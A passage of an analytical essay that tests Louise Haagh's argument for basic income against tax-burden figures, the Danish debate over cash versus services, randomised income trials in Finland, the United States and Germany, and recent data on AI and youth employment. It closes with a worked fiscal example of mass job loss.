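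Critics of Korpi and Palme argue that the link between targeting and inequality has become less clear. Haagh replies that wages have become so unequal that public spending has to do much more to even them out. She may be right, but her reply makes the theory hard to test, because the theory can then explain countries whether or not they fit the pattern.

The fiscal version of the paradox, which Haagh calls the equity trap, is easier to quantify. Haagh uses figures from a 2020 World Bank report, *Exploring Universal Basic Income*, for the share of their income that the richest tenth pay in tax and the share they would have to pay to fund a basic income large enough to reduce poverty substantially.

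| Country | Current tax burden on the richest tenth | Burden with the basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7.2% | 24.5% |
| South Africa | 19.9% | 40.3% |
| Chile | 5.4% | 38.4% |
| India | 2.2% | 68.4% |

In India, someone in the richest tenth who now pays 2.20 of every 100 rupees in tax would have to pay 68.40. In Mozambique, the payment would cost 48% of GDP. A government could avoid raising taxes by closing existing assistance schemes and sharing the money equally, but according to the World Bank this would generally leave the poorest people worse off.

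Haagh calls the burdens for Chile and India "politically unimaginable" but considers the funding more achievable in South Africa, even though the rich there would pay a slightly larger share than in Chile. The reason must be the size of the increase, which is about 20 percentage points in South Africa and 33 in Chile.

She also disagrees with the World Bank about the cause. Its report emphasises that poor countries have little income to tax, whereas Haagh thinks the deeper problem is how little they share. Chile is good evidence for her view. It has less informal employment than Brazil (28% of the workforce against 38%), yet it collects 20.2% of GDP in tax, while Brazil collects 32.3%. Average earners in Chile pay little income tax, and the top rate starts at 7.6 times average income.

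Her comparison of India with Nepal is weaker. The two countries have similar levels of informal work, but she puts tax at 7.3% of GDP in India and 20.3% in Nepal. The Indian figure is so low that it probably leaves out the taxes India's states collect. India's low income surely matters too.

Haagh's answer to the trap is "a long road" of formal jobs, broader taxes and shared insurance. She cites research suggesting that only a few countries, mostly Nordic, could sustainably fund a basic income. Her advice is prudent for a finance ministry, but a poor family in India could wait decades to benefit, and a smaller payment aimed at such families could reach them sooner.

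### Cash or services

A government that can afford a basic income could still spend the money on something else. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Anke Hassel object that paying cash to everyone would drain money from the welfare state. Supporters of universal basic services would rather provide more necessities for free.

In Denmark, the labour movement also raises this objection. The union leader Bente Sorgenfrei fears that a basic income combined with looser labour rules would weaken collective bargaining. Finn Sørensen, of the left-wing party Enhedslisten, worries that if equal payments replaced existing benefits, vulnerable people would have to apply for extra help case by case. He would prefer an end to sanctions and a 30-hour week without loss of pay. Their suspicion has some basis, because a former head of a Danish supermarket chain told a conference in 2018 that basic income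 would go well with more flexible labour relations. He also thought it would let workers leave bad employers.

Haagh agrees that a basic income would do harm if Denmark gave up its insurance and services in exchange, but she denies that it would have to. Her best historical evidence is that membership of occupational insurance schemes peaked in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when officials administered basic assistance most leniently and Denmark came closest to a basic income. So lenient assistance did not drive people out of the insurance schemes. But lenient assistance for people without work costs far less than a payment to every adult, so the example is little help in judging whether services would lose money.

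Haagh also argues that anyone who makes the public choose between cash and services has already accepted austerity. This is a fair reply to a government that is cutting taxes, but it is less convincing in a country like Denmark, which already collects about 46% of GDP in tax. Paying £800 a month to every adult in a country with ten million adults would have a gross cost of £96 billion a year. The net cost would be much lower, because many people would pay about as much in extra tax as they received. But tax rates would still have to rise, and voters who had accepted one large increase might refuse another for hospitals.

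In Danish polling that Haagh cites, about half of respondents in 1994 wanted lower taxes and slightly fewer wanted better services, but by 2015 two-thirds preferred better services. Nordic respondents are more sceptical of basic income than other Europeans. Haagh has a good case that cash and services can coexist, and the foundation model requires both. But her opponents are right that cash and services compete for the same taxes, and she has not shown how large a basic income Denmark could pay without taking money from its services.

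## What income trials and employment data show about the dispute

Denmark has never paid a basic income, but researchers in Finland, the United States and Germany have tested similar payments on small groups. In all three trials, they chose the recipients at random, so any later difference between recipients and the comparison group probably comes from the payment and not from the kind of people who received it. Haagh's survey in São Paulo could not separate these two explanations.

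| | Finland | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2017–2018 | 2020–2023 | 2021–2024 |
| Recipients | 2,000 | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | About 173,000 | 2,000, on $50 a month | 1,580 |
| Monthly payment | €560 | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| Participants | Unemployed people on minimum benefits | Adults aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | Adults aged 21 to 40 living alone on modest incomes |

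### Work, security and wellbeing

Of the three trials, the Finnish one comes closest to testing conditionality, because people who stayed out of work received roughly the same amount as before. The government replaced their minimum unemployment benefit with a tax-free payment of €560, stopped requiring them to look for work, and let them keep the full payment if they found a job. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculated that someone who took a job at €2,000 a month would lose 43% of the wage to tax and withdrawn benefits, down from 66%.

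In the first year, recipients worked an average of 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days. This difference could easily be due to chance. The gap grew to 6.6 days in the second year, but by then a benefit reform had affected the two groups differently, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the basic income. Many recipients also kept attending employment programmes that were now optional for them, probably because the programmes paid a supplement.

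Declan Gaffney warned MPs that more people would drift out of the labour market if benefits had no conditions. Finland's trial removed the conditions, and employment did not fall. However, the trial also greatly increased the financial gain from working, which may have kept some people from leaving the labour market.

The Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) reports that, in telephone interviews shortly before the trial ended, recipients were more satisfied with their lives, less depressed and more likely to feel financially protected than the comparison group. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, and satisfied people may have been more willing to respond. Pharmacy records avoid that problem. Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, cite an analysis suggesting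 that the basic income cut purchases of psychiatric drugs by 8–11%. They found that outcomes mostly returned to those of the comparison group once the payments stopped.

The American trial, run by the research organisation OpenResearch, paid recipients $1,000 a month, which raised average household income by about 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, estimate in their latest revision that the payments lowered employment by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, a recipient's own income fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the comparison group, or 16 cents for every extra dollar received.

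Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They took more interest in starting a business but were hardly more likely to start one. They did not find better jobs, although the researchers asked detailed questions about working conditions. Haagh had told MPs that employers would have to pay more for unpleasant work if people could refuse it. The American trial is a weak test of that claim, because an employer turned down by one of its 1,000 recipients could hire somebody else. The wellbeing results are more discouraging for her, because recipients reported greater wellbeing in the first year but the difference had disappeared by the second.

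The German charity Mein Grundeinkommen funded a trial with much more positive results. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* that life satisfaction rose by 0.43 of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above two-thirds of it. Recipients also felt more financially secure and more in control of their lives, and they spent an extra 1.3 hours a week with friends. Most of the improvement in mental health and wellbeing remained 18 months after the last payment.

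Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Basic income and labor supply* that employment was the same among basic income recipients and the comparison group. Recipients reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and the government collected about €90 a month less from each of them in taxes and social insurance contributions, but with only 107 recipients both differences could be due to chance.

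To explain why the money did so much more for Germans than for Americans, Bohmann and colleagues point out that the German recipients lived alone and controlled the whole payment, while American households had three members on average. Germans could also rely on near-universal health insurance. The insurance explanation would fit Haagh's expectation that a basic income works best on top of good public services, but neither trial was designed to test it.

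The German trial is the most relevant to Haagh's claim about what justifies a basic income. More than nine in ten recipients were already earning money when it began, and none had to prove a loss. If security improved their lives, that is a reason for a basic income that does not depend on machines taking jobs. The American results on wellbeing count against that reason, or at least against expecting it to apply everywhere. The findings on working hours bear instead on how large a payment a government could afford.

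### What the trials could not test

In *Public purse*, written as the Finnish trial was beginning, Haagh warned that government experiments concentrate on poor and unemployed people and "their relatively short-term behaviour". She advised supporters of basic income to think carefully about how much of their case to rest on such experiments. Her criticism of whom they study does not apply to the German trial, because it excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits, but her criticism of the focus on short-term behaviour applies to all three trials.

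People who know that a payment will stop in three years have good reason to treat it as a windfall. The German recipients saved about a third of theirs, and the Americans looked harder for work in the final year. With a payment for life, the same people might have begun a long training course, left a bad marriage or stopped working altogether. The fall in employment in the American trial grew over time, so a permanent payment could reduce employment more.

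A payment to 107 people in a country of more than 80 million cannot change wages or rents. If every cleaner in Germany received €1,200 a month, cleaning firms might have to raise wages, and landlords might raise rents. Bernhard and colleagues accept that the effects of a large scheme are "harder to predict". In *A Critical Analysis of Basic Income Experiments for Researchers, Policymakers, and Citizens* (2024), the philosopher Karl Widerquist lists community-wide and long-term effects among the difficulties of testing.

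No one in these trials paid the taxes that a universal scheme would need. Private donors funded the German payments. The Finnish government had wanted to include people with jobs, but the tax authority could not adapt its system in time. Finland left its income tax unchanged, so recipients gained more from working than they could under any realistic national scheme, according to VATT's *Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment effects*, a summary from the research institute where two of the evaluators worked.

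All three trials also took place in economies with plenty of jobs. Even in Finland, where every participant began on unemployment benefit, the share of the comparison group in work rose from 8% to 18% during the first year, according to a chart published by the American Economic Association. Trials like these can show whether people with £800 a month turn down work, but not how they would live if nobody offered them any.

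### AI and employment so far

When Haagh was making her case, some widely reported forecasts put about half of occupations at risk of automation. Martinelli (2019), in *Basic Income, Automation, and Labour Market Change*, called such claims highly controversial. Seven years later, the United States does not have mass unemployment, with an unemployment rate of 4.0% in November 2026. That does not refute the forecasts, because an occupation can be at risk for decades. Martinelli, like many others then, expected less skilled workers in routine jobs to be the most exposed, but the clearest signs of trouble now are among young people in occupations such as software development.

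The best recent evidence comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with employment in June 2026.

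Over the period, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the least exposed. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

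This falls far short of economy-wide job loss. Total employment at the firms grew by about 6% over the period, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer may now be working in a shop or still studying. She has lost a career she wanted, but she may not be counted as unemployed.

AI may not have caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers write that they do not know whether the trend will speed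 up, level off or reverse.

National figures for late 2026 show weak hiring. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects the official data, gives revised gains of 3,000 for September and 144,000 for October, so employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the three months. Hourly pay was 3.0% higher than a year before. These totals do not separate the effect of AI from anything else that makes employers cautious.

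Employment can also hold steady while the labour share, the proportion of a country's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, falls. If pay rises by 3% while profits rise by 10%, the labour share falls even though nobody has lost a job. Economists were already arguing about a long decline in the labour share when Martinelli wrote. A falling labour share matters for basic income because the revenue of a government that relies on taxing wages will grow more slowly than the economy.

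Haagh's reason for a basic income does not depend on any of these figures. A rise or fall in unemployment would make the payment more or less urgent, but it would not show whether people with secure jobs also benefit from an income that nobody can withdraw. A long trial could provide evidence against her argument if it found that an unconditional payment did no more for people's security than an equally generous benefit with conditions. The Finnish trial came close to this comparison, and its results slightly favour her argument.

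The hiring gap strengthens one of Haagh's objections, though this is an inference, since her known statements on automation predate the gap. A scheme to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI would miss most of the young people reflected in the 19% figure, because they never had the jobs. A basic income would reach them but would not give them a first job in which to learn an occupation, which Haagh considers just as important.

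AI may now be leaving more highly educated people in insecure work, which could make basic income more popular. In Martinelli's analysis of public opinion, this group supported basic income most strongly, while workers in routine jobs were generally no more likely than others to support it.

### If half the adults had no work

Current employment figures do not rule out much larger job losses later, especially as AI is improving so quickly. The following test applies Haagh's ideas to such a future. It is an inference from her definitions, not something she has said.

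Three of Haagh's four forms of control (dynamic, static and cooperative) depend on organised work because they concern people's occupations, working hours and colleagues. Only constant control, the security of an income and a home, could continue much as before without it. A call handler whose occupation had disappeared for good would have a basic income and a great deal of free time, but without a career to plan or colleagues, she could not benefit from much of Haagh's programme.

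People who lose their jobs might find another purpose in study, caring or voluntary work, but the trials offer only modest support for this. Some Finnish recipients told interviewers that the payment had helped them to volunteer or care for relatives, but the extra activity seems to have come mostly from people who were already active. American participants used little of their extra time for education or childcare, though people who choose to work an hour less each week may behave differently from people who have no work at all.

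Haagh's reason for the payment would still apply if people had no prospect of a job, because they would need secure subsistence at least as much as people between jobs do now. But the payment might lose its funding.

In a hypothetical society of 100 adults, a basic income of £8,000 a year for each adult costs £800,000. If 75 of them have jobs paying £40,000 on average, a 30% tax on wages raises £900,000, which covers the basic income and leaves £100,000 for all other public spending. If only 50 have jobs at the same average wage, the tax raises £600,000, which is £200,000 less than the basic income alone costs.

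It could close the gap by cutting the payment to £6,000 or by raising the tax to 40%. At the higher rate, someone earning £40,000 would pay £16,000 and get £8,000 back, so their net cost would rise from £4,000 to £8,000 a year. The same shortfall would arise if all 75 kept their jobs but their average pay fell to about £26,700, because the original tax would again raise only £600,000.

The example is simpler than any real tax system, but it shows a problem for Haagh. In her account, a sustainable basic income depends on formal jobs and broad taxes, and severe job loss would remove many of those jobs. It would also create her equality paradox in a rich country, because the need for a basic income would grow as fewer people earned enough to fund it.

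### Other money and other work

The obvious reply is to tax capital. If machines do the work of the 25 people who lost their jobs, the £1 million that employers used to pay them may go to the machines' owners as profit. A 20% tax on that profit would close the £200,000 gap. But some of the profit might belong to companies abroad, and competition might turn the rest into lower prices, which would let the basic income buy more but leave less profit to tax.

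Haagh should have no objection in principle to a tax on capital, since taxing profits and dividends raises a country's rating on her tax score. But relying on taxes that fall only on the rich lowers it. She would probably accept such a tax as one part of a broad system and worry about a country where most adults paid no tax.

With public ownership, the government would receive profits directly. A fifth of the shares in the companies that own the machines would bring in the missing £200,000 if the companies paid out all their profits. The 5% stake in leading AI companies that press reports describe would bring in £50,000. Because profits vary from year to year, the government would need reserves to keep the payment steady. By Haagh's standards, ownership has an advantage over a tax because shares can carry votes, which the public could use to influence which jobs companies automate. A fund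 that only distributed dividends would not give the public this influence.

Shorter hours would restore more of what Haagh values. The work that 50 people now do full-time could be shared among 75, each working about 27 hours a week instead of 40. All would have an occupation, colleagues and time for their families. However, if hourly pay stayed the same, total wages would still be £2 million, and the tax would still raise only £600,000. Danish campaigners who want a shorter week without loss of pay would avoid that problem by making employers pay more per hour, but this would also give employers a stronger reason to automate.

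Haagh suggested moving people into care, health promotion and conservation. Suppose the government hired the 25 people without work as carers on £40,000 each. Their wages would cost £1 million, bringing total spending, including the basic income, to £1.8 million. The tax on wages would again raise £900,000, so the government would need another £900,000, or nine-tenths of the profits in the example. Families who now pay for care privately could contribute, and lower wages would reduce the bill, but expanding care would cost far more than paying the basic income alone.

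A small job guarantee programme in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl gives some idea of what the extra money could buy. It offered jobs to people who had been unemployed for at least nine months, and nearly all of them accepted. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief by the economist Maximilian Kasy, who also worked on the German trial, and Lukas Lehner, reports large gains in social contact, recognition and daily structure. Kasy and Lehner argue that cash alone does not reliably provide these things, and recommend a basic income for everyone and guaranteed jobs for those who need them.

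The programme's net cost was only about €220 per participant a month, partly because participants drew less in benefits. A country could not count on the cost per participant staying that low if a quarter of its adults needed such jobs, and it would also have to find useful work that machines were not already doing more cheaply.
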